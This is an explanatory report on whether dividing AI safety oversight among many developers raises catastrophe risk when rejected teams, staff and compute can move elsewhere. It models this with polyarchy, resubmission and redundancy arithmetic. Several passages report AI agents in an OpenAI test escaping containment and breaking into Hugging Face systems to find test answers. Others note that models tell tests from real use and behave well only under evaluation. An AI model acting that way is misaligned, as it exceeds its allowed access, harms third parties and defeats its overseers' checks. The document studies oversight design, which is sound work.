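# Does Splitting AI Safety Oversight Among Many Developers Raise or Lower Risk When Staff and Compute Can Move?

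## Who decides whether an AI system is safe, and what can move between developers

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, mostly decide for themselves whether a system is safe enough to train or release. A committee inside the company decides, sometimes after hearing from outside evaluators, and in some places a public regulator can intervene. This arrangement is called split oversight, because a separate overseer judges each developer's systems by its own standard. Under common oversight, a single overseer would judge every developer's systems. Whether splitting oversight makes a catastrophe more or less likely depends a good deal on what people do after an overseer refuses to approve a system.

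Suppose a company's safety board refuses a training run because it thinks the resulting model might act outside its makers' control. The team that designed the run disagrees, resigns, joins a smaller company and rents compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that training needs) from a cloud provider. Some months later, the smaller company's board, which has a looser standard and has never seen the first board's reasons, lets the team start much the same run. The move reduces the refusal to little more than a delay if the first board was right, but corrects a mistake if it was wrong. Under common oversight, the team would have faced the same overseer at its new employer and presumably received the same answer, right or wrong.

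Oversight here means the power both to examine an AI system or project and to stop it. Many people have only one of these powers. An academic can test a released model but can't withdraw it, and a cloud provider can cut off a customer without knowing what the customer is training. The US government acquired something like both powers in June 2026. On 2 June, President Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary federal review, to which companies may submit their most powerful models up to 30 days before release, as PPC Land (2026) reported. The same month, according to Fortune (2026), the government placed Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models under export controls, which in effect took them off the market, and let them return after working with the company on security. The review is weak because developers can skip it, and export controls are a blunt way to stop a model, but officials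 who can use both still count as overseers under this definition.

Overseers err in two directions. A false approval lets an unsafe system or project go ahead, and a false rejection stops a safe one.

### Developers, overseers, rules and checks

People who call for "more overseers" or "one regulator" may be referring to the number of developers, overseers, rules, or checks each system goes through. These numbers tend to change together, because a new company usually has its own board and safety policy. That makes it easy to mistake the effects of one for those of another.

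The number of developers can rise without any change in who examines their systems. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Department of Commerce, agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, according to RTTNews' *U.S. Government Steps Up AI Oversight With New Testing Agreements* (2026). CAISI already had agreements with other developers, so the same examiner now covers more companies. Fragmentation, the division of an industry's staff and compute among more independent developers, changes only the number of developers.

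The number of overseers can change while the developers and their safety terms stay the same. In September 2026 six companies signed the White House accord, a voluntary set of safety terms under which each company has its own outside auditor and board committee. The signatories have no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. If the government had appointed one auditor with the power to stop a project, and taken that power from the boards, the six companies would have had one overseer under the same safety terms. In the European Union, by contrast, a single body, the European Commission, has been able since 2 August 2026 to evaluate any provider's models, restrict access to them and impose fines, as Stan (2026) describes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

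*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) separates the question of who writes a requirement from that of who oversees compliance, and places requirements on a scale from high-level principles to specific rules. One example of a principle is that frontier AI systems should be safe and secure. If twenty overseers apply that principle, each has to work out what "safe" requires, so there will in effect be twenty standards. A rule that tells developers to test for dangerous capabilities by a fixed protocol leaves overseers far less to interpret. A common rule, meaning one binding limit that applies to every developer whoever inspects compliance, therefore holds developers to the same standard only to the extent that it is specific.

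Schuett and colleagues nonetheless recommend starting mainly with principles, under close supervision by regulators and third parties, and adding more specific rules over time. They argue that safety practice is still young, and that specific rules go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. They say their recommendation assumes, among other things, that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. Anyone who rejects those assumptions may prefer more rules from the start.

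The number of checks, meaning how many separate examinations one system goes through, can grow while a single body keeps the decision. Under the accord, an internal team and an outside auditor both report to one board committee. Checks can also come from several overseers at once. PPC Land noted that the European Commission confirmed an agreement for access to Anthropic's Mythos model one day before Trump signed the order on federal review. One developer may answer to its own board and to both US and EU authorities, an arrangement that neither "split" nor "common" describes well.

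Adding more checks may not add much protection if they all rely on the same kind of test. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, found that models more commonly distinguish a test from real-world use than they did a year earlier. A model that behaves well whenever it detects a test could pass three checks of the same kind about as easily as one.

| What changes | What stays fixed | Present-day example | Source |
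|---|---|---|---|
| Developers: more companies come before the same examiner | The examiner and its kind of review | CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to the companies whose models it tests before release | RTTNews |
| Overseers: one for each company, or one for all | The companies and the safety terms they follow | Six signatories of the White House accord share one text, and each has its own board committee; a single auditor with power to stop projects could have replaced the six | Business Standard |
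| Rules: one for each company, or one text for all | The companies and their in-house overseers | Twelve companies published or updated their own safety frameworks in 2025; the accord gives its signatories shared terms and leaves the judging in-house | Bengio and colleagues; Business Standard |
| Checks: more examinations of each system | The company, the system and the body that decides | Under the accord an internal team and an outside auditor report to the same board committee | Business Standard |

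The distinctions in the table matter when interpreting evidence. If an industry with five regulators has more accidents than an industry with one, the cause might be the number of regulators, differences between their rules, or a larger number of firms. Merging the regulators would help only if having several of them caused the additional accidents.

### What can move, and how fast

Mobility is how readily staff or compute move to another organisation or place when oversight becomes stricter where they are. Engineers who change jobs for higher pay show that moving is easy, but not that a safety board's refusal would make them leave. An industry where people change jobs constantly could still have low mobility in this sense, if hardly anyone leaves over safety decisions or if every employer is equally strict.

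In the short run, staff move by changing jobs. They take what they know, including how to set up a large run, which methods failed and what the refused plan contained, but they can't lawfully take the code or the trained model. Compute usually moves through a change in who has access to the chips, while the chips stay where they are. A team that has lost access to its old employer's data centre rents capacity in another one. How quickly it can do so depends on how much capacity is available and whether the seller vets its customers.

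Staff and compute can move in more ways over a longer period. People who have left a developer can start a company if they find investors, and a company that cannot rent enough chips can build a data centre, possibly in a country with lighter rules. These moves take far more money and time than changing jobs or renting chips. An overseer who tightens a standard might therefore see almost no movement in the first year and a good deal by the fifth, and a one-year study would miss most of it.

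A training run needs both people and chips, so the speed at which a project can move between developers depends on whichever is harder to move. If the team in the example could resign within a month but nobody would rent it enough compute, the refusal would hold. A company with idle chips but nobody who can run a large training job couldn't go ahead either. Restricting either staff or compute may therefore be enough to slow a move, and an overseer can choose which to restrict.

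If one overseer covers every company in a country, a project cannot move to a laxer company there, but it can still move abroad, beyond the overseer's reach.

Reviewers (the evaluators, auditors and regulators who examine AI systems) can change employers, as can builders (the researchers and engineers who make the systems). When a builder leaves a strict developer, some of the dangerous work may move too, whereas when a reviewer leaves, the work stays and the people left behind are worse at noticing problems with it, though the reviewer's next employer may get better at this. Review teams can be small enough for this to matter. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July 2026, so six resignations would remove a sixth of it. A developer that hired those six people would change the quality of oversight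 for every other developer under the same regulator, even if no compute moved.

### Three measures of risk

When people compare ways of organising oversight, "more dangerous" can mean at least three things. It can mean a higher chance of at least one catastrophe by some date, a higher chance of catastrophe given that somebody reaches advanced AI, or a higher expected number of failures, which is the average count if the same years could be run many times.

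An oversight arrangement can lower the overall chance of catastrophe while raising the chance of catastrophe if advanced AI is reached. The following example uses invented figures and assumes that only advanced AI can cause the catastrophe. Under a lenient arrangement, developers have a 90% chance of reaching advanced AI by a given date, and 8% of those cases end in catastrophe by then. The chance of catastrophe by that date is 0.9 × 0.08, or 7.2%. Under stricter oversight, careful developers stop, while some careless ones carry on elsewhere. The chance of reaching advanced AI by the date falls to 50%, but the developers who reach it are less careful on average, and 12% of those cases end in catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe by that date is then 0.5 × 0.12, or 6%.

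The stricter arrangement has lowered the overall chance to 6% but raised the chance given that advanced AI arrives to 12%. Which figure deserves more weight depends on what happens in the years after the date. The 12% will worry someone who thinks advanced AI will come a little later anyway, since most of the improvement would then be postponement. Someone who expects to use the extra years to learn how to build such systems safely will give more weight to the 6%.

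The expected number of failures and the chance of at least one failure can also move in opposite directions. In a hypothetical case, ten developers each have one unsafe project. A single overseer judges all ten and has a 2% chance of a blind spot that leads it to approve every one; otherwise it catches them all. The expected number of false approvals is 0.2, and the chance of at least one is 2%. If ten overseers replace it, each judging one project with an independent 1% chance of error, the expected number falls to 0.1, but the chance of at least one false approval rises to about 9.6%.

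The lower number of failures is an improvement if the world can recover from each one and the damage adds up. If the world could not recover from even one failure, the important measure is the chance of at least one, and the number hardly matters.

### When one developer's failure harms others

These questions matter more because of shared hazard, the risk that one developer's failure harms everyone, including its rivals and people who never dealt with it. In a small, recoverable case in July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

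OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of their safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI (2026), the models got out of the closed test environment, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers. Between 11 and 13 July, the models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines for processing datasets and downloaded four private code repositories, according to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026). They also used accounts on four other online services.

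Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reported unauthorised access to some of its internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with its public models. Hugging Face didn't yet know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and publicly disclosed its role on 21 July. It said that none of its customer data, products or services was affected. Hugging Face had no say in whether OpenAI ran the test, and stricter oversight of Hugging Face's own AI work would not have prevented it.

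### Who oversees frontier developers at the end of 2026

AI companies still usually oversee the safety of their own systems. In 2025, companies published or updated twelve frameworks describing how each plans to manage risk as its models improve. Bengio and colleagues note that most such risk management remains voluntary, though a few jurisdictions are starting to write parts of it into law. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and report serious incidents to the state.

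Outside evaluators are becoming a more regular part of AI oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary accord that commits SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to outside audits as well as internal controls. At a meeting with US officials on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of these arrangements requires a developer to get a public body's permission before starting a training run.

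European officials now have the power to stop a model, but so far they have mostly asked questions. The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In early November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped their test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that Brussels lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also reports her saying that several US states were investigating.

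In December the European Commission was planning formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month or in January, according to sources cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The escapes happened during internal tests, and the EU's AI Act contains exemptions for research, but the sources said the Commission could still treat the escapes as a failure to assess risk.

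## When one wrong approval is enough to cause a catastrophe

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (a 1985 discussion paper, published as a journal article in 1986), Sah and Stiglitz compared market economies with bureaucratic ones. They assumed that everyone who judges projects sometimes accepts bad ones and rejects good ones, then calculated how the arrangement of the judges changes the whole system's mistakes, including false approvals.

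Here, a hierarchy means that a project needs every reviewer's approval. A lower bureau reviews the project first and passes it to a higher bureau only if the lower one approves. In a polyarchy, one approval is enough. If the first firm rejects a project, the project goes to the other firm, which may accept it.

Let a be the chance that a reviewer approves an unsafe project, and r the chance that it rejects a safe one. An unsafe project gets through a hierarchy only if every reviewer errs, but it gets through a polyarchy if any one of them does. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) gives the general formulas for n reviewers whose errors are independent.

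| Arrangement | False approval | False rejection | Example with a = 10% and r = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | a | r | 10% and 20% |
| Hierarchy of n reviewers | aⁿ | 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ | Two reviewers: 1% and 36% |
| Polyarchy of n reviewers | 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ | rⁿ | Two reviewers: 19% and 4% |

With two reviewers, a polyarchy and a hierarchy differ only when the reviewers disagree about a project, which the polyarchy accepts and the hierarchy rejects. The better arrangement therefore depends on whether such projects are worth doing on average. Suppose good and bad projects are equally common, and a good one gains as much as a bad one loses. Sah and Stiglitz showed that a polyarchy then does better whenever reviewers reject good projects more often than they accept bad ones, as they do in the table. Assuming equal gains and losses is reasonable for many commercial ventures, but not for a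 project that could cause a catastrophe.

Common oversight corresponds to the first row of the table, a single reviewer. A hierarchy is stricter because every overseer would have to approve every project. Split oversight becomes a polyarchy when a team that one overseer has refused can take its project to another. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) cites earlier work on arrangements between a hierarchy and a polyarchy, which achieve combinations of errors that neither can but require consulting more people.

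### Five developers with one unsafe project each

Suppose five developers each propose one unsafe project, rejected projects are never reviewed again, and any overseer has a 10% chance of approving an unsafe project it examines. If the five overseers under split oversight err independently, the chance that they reject all five projects is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance of at least one wrong approval is 41%.

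Now suppose one overseer judges all five projects and makes the same error on all of them or on none. For example, its standard test might miss the one danger they share. The overseer has a 90% chance of stopping all five and a 10% chance of approving all five.

| Outcome | Five overseers with independent errors | One overseer making the same error on all five |
|---|---|---|
| No false approval | 59% | 90% |
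| Exactly one | 33% | 0% |
| Two or more | 8% | 10% |
| All five pass | 0.001% | 10% |
| Expected number of false approvals | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two arrangements have the same expected number of false approvals. If a single false approval is enough to cause a catastrophe, common oversight is about four times safer. Split oversight looks much better if the world could withstand one or two failures but not five at once.

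The figures for common oversight depend entirely on the assumption that the single overseer wrongly approves either all five projects or none. If its mistakes were unrelated, such as misreading one file out of five, it would also have a 41% chance of at least one false approval. Five separate overseers who all relied on the same faulty test would have a 10% chance, and would pass all five projects whenever they passed one. Merging overseers therefore reduces the chance of at least one false approval only to the extent that it makes their errors more correlated. It probably does so to some extent, because one body tends to have one set of methods and one group of senior staff, but the full drop from 41% to 10% is unlikely.

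### When a rejected team can try again

In the example so far, a rejection is final. In the next calculation, which is this report's own illustration, a rejected team can look for another overseer. Sah and Stiglitz's polyarchy is the special case in which every rejected project reaches the next reviewer.

Suppose a team can take an unsafe project to up to n overseers, each of whom approves it with probability a if it reaches them. After each rejection, the team has probability m of getting the same project in front of an overseer who has not yet seen it. The first overseer approves the project with probability a. The second approves it only if the first rejects it (probability 1 − a), the team reaches the second (m), and the second then approves it (a), which gives a probability of m(1 − a) × a. Approval by the third requires another rejection and another successful move, so its probability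 is [m(1 − a)]² × a, and so on up to the nth.

These outcomes exclude one another, so their probabilities add up. Writing q for m(1 − a), the total is

a(1 + q + q² + … + qⁿ⁻¹).

The sum in brackets is a geometric series. Multiplying it by 1 − q cancels every term except 1 and −qⁿ, so for q below 1 it equals (1 − qⁿ)/(1 − q). The chance that the unsafe project passes is therefore

a(1 − [m(1 − a)]ⁿ) / (1 − m(1 − a)).

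With a = 0.1, n = 5 and m = 0.5, q is 0.45. The five terms are 10%, 4.5%, 2.0%, 0.9% and 0.4%, which add up to about 18%.

Second chances also help safe projects. Each overseer approves a safe project with probability 1 − r, so its chance of passing is (1 − r)(1 − [mr]ⁿ)/(1 − mr), and its chance of being falsely rejected is one minus that. The table uses r = 0.2. Its last column is for the earlier case of five developers, each with an unsafe project, when every project can move independently.

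| m | One unsafe project passes | One safe project never passes | At least one of five unsafe projects passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 20% | 41% |
| 0.25 | 13% | 16% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 11% | 63% |
| 0.75 | 26% | 6% | 78% |
| 1 | 41% | 0.03% | 93% |

At m = 0, when each of five unsafe projects has a single hearing, the chance that at least one is wrongly approved is 41%. At m = 1, the chance for a single unsafe project is also 41%, because it can have up to five hearings. With five unsafe projects at m = 1, each can have up to five hearings, and the chance of at least one false approval reaches 93%. The expected number of false approvals also rises, from 0.5 to about 2, so split and common oversight are no longer tied on that measure once teams can move.

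The series in the derivation, 1 + q + q² and so on, is the average number of overseers who examine the project. Multiplying that number by a gives the project's chance of passing. At m = 0.5, about 1.8 overseers examine an unsafe project on average, and even an unlimited supply of overseers would raise its chance of passing only from 17.8% to 18.2%. At m = 1, each additional overseer gives the team another chance at approval, and with 20 of them the project passes 88% of the time. A team that founds a company with its own safety board adds an overseer, which increases n. New overseers therefore add much more risk when rejected teams nearly always reach them than when they rarely do.

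All these figures assume that a second overseer's error is unrelated to the first's. But if a project doesn't fool the first overseer, it may well not fool the second either. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) measured this kind of agreement among AI reviewers. In the study, 28 language models approved or rejected items whose quality was already known, in four tasks: checking factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and the truthfulness of answers. The paper treats each reviewer's judgement as a combination of a component that all reviewers share and one of its own, and uses a correlation between 0 and 1 to measure how large the shared component is. For bad items, the correlation between openly downloadable models from different families averaged about 0.6.

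In that model, with five reviewers who each have a 10% false approval rate, a correlation of 0.6 lowers the chance that an unsafe project eventually passes at m = 1 from 41% to about 27%. It also makes second opinions less useful, raising the chance that all five reviewers reject a safe project from 0.03% to nearly 4%. Language models marking benchmark questions are a weak guide to how far company safety boards agree, but a correlation well below 1 still leaves much of the danger from repeated attempts. When Li and Hai ran one model several times, the correlation was close to 1, and five such reviewers would differ little from one.

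Overseers could also tell one another about their rejections, since a rejected project is more likely to be unsafe. Suppose 100 projects are proposed, 90 safe and 10 unsafe, with the same error rates as before. The first overseer approves 72 safe projects and 1 unsafe one, and rejects 18 safe projects and 9 unsafe ones. One third of the rejected projects are unsafe, compared with one tenth of those proposed. If all the rejected projects go to a second overseer with the same standard, it will approve an average of 14.4 safe projects and 0.9 unsafe ones. About one in 17 of its approvals will be wrong, compared with one in 73 of the first overseer's.

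An overseer who doesn't know which projects others have rejected has to judge them by the same standard as new ones. Sah and Stiglitz noted that labelling rejected projects would allow a different standard for each group, at the cost of running the labelling. Suppose that overseers who learn of an earlier rejection approve 2% of unsafe projects instead of 10%. With five overseers and full mobility, an unsafe project's chance of passing drops from 41% to 17%. If this wariness also leads them to approve only half of the safe projects that others have rejected, the chance that a safe project never passes is still only about 1%. On these figures, a shared register of refusals removes most of the added risk and keeps most of the benefit of second opinions. The register works only if the next overseer recognises the project, which may be hard if the team has renamed it and changed some details.

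Even without labels, a sensible overseer would be stricter if it knew that it was receiving projects others had rejected. Sah and Stiglitz showed that, under some simplifying assumptions, firms in a polyarchy set a higher bar than bureaus in a hierarchy, because each firm knows that nobody will recheck its decision and that some of its projects have already been rejected elsewhere. With this higher bar, a polyarchy does not necessarily accept more bad projects than a hierarchy. However, each firm sets its bar to suit itself and ignores how its own rejects lower the average quality of the projects other firms receive.

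Raising the bar also requires evidence that comes in degrees. In their 1988 article, Sah and Stiglitz considered reviewers who receive only a good sign or a bad sign about each project. If the signs are reasonably reliable, each reviewer does best to follow them, whatever the others do. An overseer whose only evidence is a pass or a fail on a test is in much the same position, and would need a harder test to be stricter.

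### The unilateralist's curse

The resubmission formula follows one project as it moves between overseers. A similar problem arises even if no project moves, when several organisations can each decide to do the same thing. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg argued in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) that in such cases somebody will go ahead too often, even if everyone means well. One of their examples is the arrival of wild rabbits in Australia. Many people could have introduced them, and in 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin did, reportedly thinking that a few "could do little harm". The rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

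The argument has five premises:

1. Several people or organisations can each carry out an initiative alone, whatever the others think of it.
2. The initiative has the same value whoever carries it out.
3. Each of them wants to act only if the initiative serves the common good.
4. Each estimates its value with some random error. The errors are independent and lean neither towards optimism nor towards pessimism.
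5. Each acts if its own estimate is above zero.

The most optimistic estimate therefore decides whether the initiative goes ahead. As a group grows, the average of its estimates tends to get closer to the truth, but the highest estimate tends to rise further above it. Bostrom and colleagues illustrated this with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. If the true value of the initiative is −1, a single agent wrongly goes ahead 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent goes ahead is about 50% with four agents and 58% with five.

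The third premise makes this problem more troubling for AI oversight than one caused by greed, because honest disagreement is enough to produce it. Replacing every self-interested board member with a conscientious one would not remove it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies the argument to AI on the grounds that even developers who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe, and that the least cautious may determine the outcome.

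Some of the premises fit AI developers only loosely. Contrary to the second premise, a training run may be safer at a company with good security than at one without. A company's safety board may also favour the company, and if this raises its estimates, false approvals will be more common than in the model. The fourth premise fails when overseers rely on the same tests and experts. Their errors are then correlated, so one of them is less likely to be far more optimistic than the rest, which makes false approvals less common.

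As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues proposed a principle of conformity, under which someone in this situation who is acting for the common good should become less willing to act alone, until the group as a whole no longer acts too often. They describe three ways to do this: talking to one another, correcting one's own judgement, and deferring to a group or institution.

Talking means sharing data and reasoning before anybody acts. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the parties may not know who the others are, that the information may itself be dangerous to spread, and that people often still disagree after a full discussion. The danger of spreading information is an obstacle for AI because a board that explains in detail why a training run was too risky may end up explaining how to carry it out.

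An agent can correct its own judgement by asking what the initiative is probably worth if everyone else has decided against it. Careful bidders at an auction similarly bid less than their own estimate, because they know the winner is often the person who has overestimated most. In Bostrom and colleagues' example, the values of initiatives are themselves normally distributed around zero. A lone agent should then act on any estimate above 0, but two agents should each require an estimate of at least 0.54, and four should each require at least 1.

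This correction is the best argument for split oversight in the model. With four overseers and a bar of 1, the chance that at least one approves a project whose true value is −1 falls from 50% to about 9%. The chance that all four reject a project worth +1 is about 6%. A single overseer with its bar at 0 gets each of these projects wrong 16% of the time. Four independent overseers who correct for one another therefore make both errors less often than one overseer, because four estimates contain more information than one.

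The improvement depends on all four overseers making the correction. If one keeps its bar at 0, the chance that somebody approves the bad project rises to about 21%, higher than under the single overseer. The overseers also have to know roughly how many others could approve the same project, and they may all miss a newly founded company. Bostrom and colleagues themselves doubt that people can usually reason this way.

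Deference is less demanding because participants can keep their own opinions as long as they don't act on them. The simplest rule, which Bostrom and colleagues suggest half in jest, is to let the tallest person able to act decide for everyone. It has the same structure as common oversight, in which one reviewer decides regardless of the others' optimism. The rule removes the group's tendency to act too often, but not the decider's own errors. In Bostrom and colleagues' five-agent example, a majority vote did better and came close to the results of a decider who knew the action's true value.

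Existing laws can serve the same purpose if everyone follows them, and so can a temporary agreement. In 1974 a group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines. National law works less well when the harm can cross borders. If each country decides for itself, the country with the most favourable view of the project is the most likely to allow it, so the unilateralist's curse applies to governments too.

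The curse also works in reverse. If any member of a group can block an initiative, the member with the most pessimistic estimate decides, and too little gets done. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Requiring every AI overseer's consent would create the same problem, which also produced the 36% false rejection rate in the two-reviewer hierarchy.

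Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepted the argument but thought that institutions often deal with the problem already. A chemist who finds a promising drug molecule with possible side effects should usually send it on to the next stage of development, even if rival chemists would not, because later stages exist largely to find such dangers. Entrepreneurs likewise serve society by trying ideas that most people think worthless. He concluded that the curse matters most when there is a small chance of an extreme disaster, when regulation is weak, and when a technology is new. He thought future AI would meet all three conditions, unlike the AI of 2016.

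As the drug example shows, a wrong decision to begin a project does less harm when someone independent will examine the project again before it can hurt anyone. For AI, that safeguard is weaker if the danger can arise during training or internal testing, before anyone decides whether to release the system. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during a test.

### Approvals that can be undone, and rejections that do harm

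Many approvals are reversible. A company can stop a training run halfway or withdraw a model from sale, and US export controls temporarily took two of Anthropic's models off the market in June 2026. Bostrom and colleagues say the unilateralist's curse is milder but still present when an action can be undone, because undoing it takes resources and the harm may come before anyone notices the mistake.

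Suppose somebody catches 80% of false approvals in time. In the resubmission example, the chance that an unsafe project passes and does harm falls from 10% to 2% without mobility, and from 41% to 8% with full mobility. Full mobility still makes the harm about four times as likely, as long as the chance of catching a mistake is the same in both cases. That chance depends on how quickly somebody notices the mistake and how quickly the harm spreads. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI noticed the suspicious activity six days after the break-in had ended. Little could be reversed if a harm spread within hours or somebody stole a copy of a model.

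False rejections also do harm. People may die for lack of medicines that a rejected safe system might have helped to find. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on a discussion forum, argues that history favours people who acted against the majority, citing Ignaz Semmelweis, Harriet Tubman and Oskar Schindler. It adds that an early version of Bostrom and colleagues' paper admitted that the principle of conformity might have required Galileo to obey the Church. The essay concludes that people who want to stop a project should argue from its specific harms, and that a general rule of deference would slow progress everywhere.

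Bostrom and colleagues accept that lone action may have done more good than harm in the past. They suggest that people may remember its successes better than its failures. They also think that scholars in earlier centuries were often too deferential, so the curse may have pushed them closer to the right amount of boldness. A reader commenting on the essay objects that Galileo's case falls outside the argument's premises because he and the Church did not share an idea of the common good. The historical record is a poor guide to catastrophes that nobody could recover from, since nobody judging the record has lived through one. The specific arguments the essay calls for are harder to provide for AI than for weapons, whose dangers it describes as widely understood, because people disagree about specifics such as whether a training run could get out of control.

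In the resubmission example, going from no mobility to full mobility raises an unsafe project's chance of passing by 31 percentage points and lowers a safe project's chance of rejection by 20 points. By this rough comparison, if one project in 100 is unsafe, mobility does more harm than good once the harm from an unsafe project is more than about 64 times the benefit of a safe one. If only one in 1,000 is unsafe, the threshold is about 645 times. The harm from a chatbot that sometimes gives bad legal advice is well below both thresholds, while the harm from a system that could kill millions of people is far above them. Much of the disagreement over moving rejected projects is therefore about how common catastrophic projects are and how bad they would be.

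Safety research complicates the comparison, because wrongly rejecting a safety project can increase the number of later false approvals. Suppose a rejected project would have produced a better test that cut every overseer's false approval rate from 10% to 5%. For the five developers with independent overseers and no mobility, the chance of at least one false approval would have fallen from 41% to 23%. Under a single overseer who makes the same error on all five, it would have fallen from 10% to 5%. If that single overseer had rejected the research, the team could not have taken it to another overseer.

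## What several overseers catch that one misses

If a single overseer for all developers wrongly stops a useful project or approves a dangerous one, nobody else can overrule it. The four arguments for having several overseers concern backup, corruption, learning and concentrated power. The arguments about backup and corruption apply only when several overseers examine the same system. Many AI systems today have only their developer's own board to stop them. Those about learning and power apply even when each overseer deals with a different developer.

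### Backup checks

In his 1969 article *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*, the political scientist Martin Landau defended duplication in government against reformers who saw overlapping agencies as waste and wanted to merge them. He pointed out that engineers make reliable machines out of unreliable parts by adding spares. If each part fails one time in ten, independently of the others, each spare cuts the chance of total failure to a tenth. He saw the US Constitution as a similar design, in which a bad law has to get past two chambers, a presidential veto and the courts.

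The argument depends on each backup being able to do the whole job, failing independently of the others, and not making the others worse. An overseer can do the whole job only if it can stop the system alone. If a team that is refused approval can try elsewhere, an extra overseer raises its chance of approval, whereas a backup should lower it. If a developer's own board is the only body that can stop its systems, those systems have no backup, however many boards the industry has.

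Reliability engineers have a simple way to drop the assumption of independence, usually called the beta-factor model. Suppose each check misses a fault with probability p, and a fraction β of those misses comes from a cause that defeats every check at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. For AI it might be a test that everyone uses, or a belief that everyone holds about which dangers matter. Two checks both miss the fault if the shared cause strikes, which has probability βp, or if each misses it for a reason of its own, which has probability (1 − β)p for one check and ((1 − β)p)² for both. Ignoring the small chance that both things happen, the total is

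βp + ((1 − β)p)².

If two checks each miss 10% of faults and their misses have no shared causes, both will miss the same fault 1% of the time. If a fifth of each check's misses have a shared cause, that rises to about 2.6%, with 2% from the shared cause and 0.64% (8% squared) from independent misses. Each additional check multiplies the 0.64% by another 8%, but the 2% stays the same.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Two checks | Three checks | Five checks |
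|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 20% | 2.6% | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

When a fifth of the misses have a common cause, adding checks can't bring the combined miss rate below 2%. Halving that shared fraction, β, brings the rate down to 1.8% with only two checks. A second overseer who works differently from the first therefore reduces misses more than many overseers who work alike. But β is hard to estimate before something goes wrong, because when a shared cause makes every check miss a problem, there is no disagreement between them to notice.

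A common overseer could get much the same benefit by having two teams examine each system with different methods. So Landau's argument supports separate overseers only if they share fewer causes of failure than two teams in one organisation would. That's plausible, since teams under one director may share a budget, a deadline and a view of which dangers matter. But separate overseers can also share causes of failure, such as a common supplier.

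### When extra checks backfire

The political scientist Scott Sagan questioned Landau's assumption that adding a backup leaves the other checks as good as before. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government hurried to deploy more guards at nuclear sites, and experts told Congress that it should add still more. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan warned that this could make the sites less secure, for three reasons. Each added guard is another person who might be working for terrorists. Guards may try less hard when they expect others to act. And people who feel well protected may take bigger risks.

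Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested these ideas in a computer simulation of a guard force that grows whenever the public feels unsafe. When he included infiltration, security improved at first and then declined before reaching its target, because recruitment outran the managers' ability to supervise the guards. Slacking wasted some of the extra guards and made infiltration worse. Overconfidence alone did not reduce security, but it left the sites more exposed to infiltrators.

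The result comes from a simulation because field data on nuclear security are hard to get, and the decline depends on assuming that supervision capacity stays fixed while the guard force grows. Ghaffarzadegan also reports two replies to Sagan. Yellman thought Sagan had overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy. Apostolakis doubted that an extra guard counts as redundancy, since one guard cannot necessarily do the whole job.

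The beta-factor formula gives some idea of how large these effects would have to be to cancel the gain from a second overseer. Take two AI overseers who each miss 10% of unsafe systems, with a fifth of the misses shared. If both became less careful, each would have to miss about 27% before the pair did worse than one overseer who still missed 10%. The gain would also disappear if the developer, relying on the second overseer, submitted nearly four times as many unsafe systems. People whose only job is checking probably wouldn't slacken that much, but a developer in a hurry might well take more risks if its managers came to see the overseers as responsible for finding problems.

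### One supplier's fault at four developers

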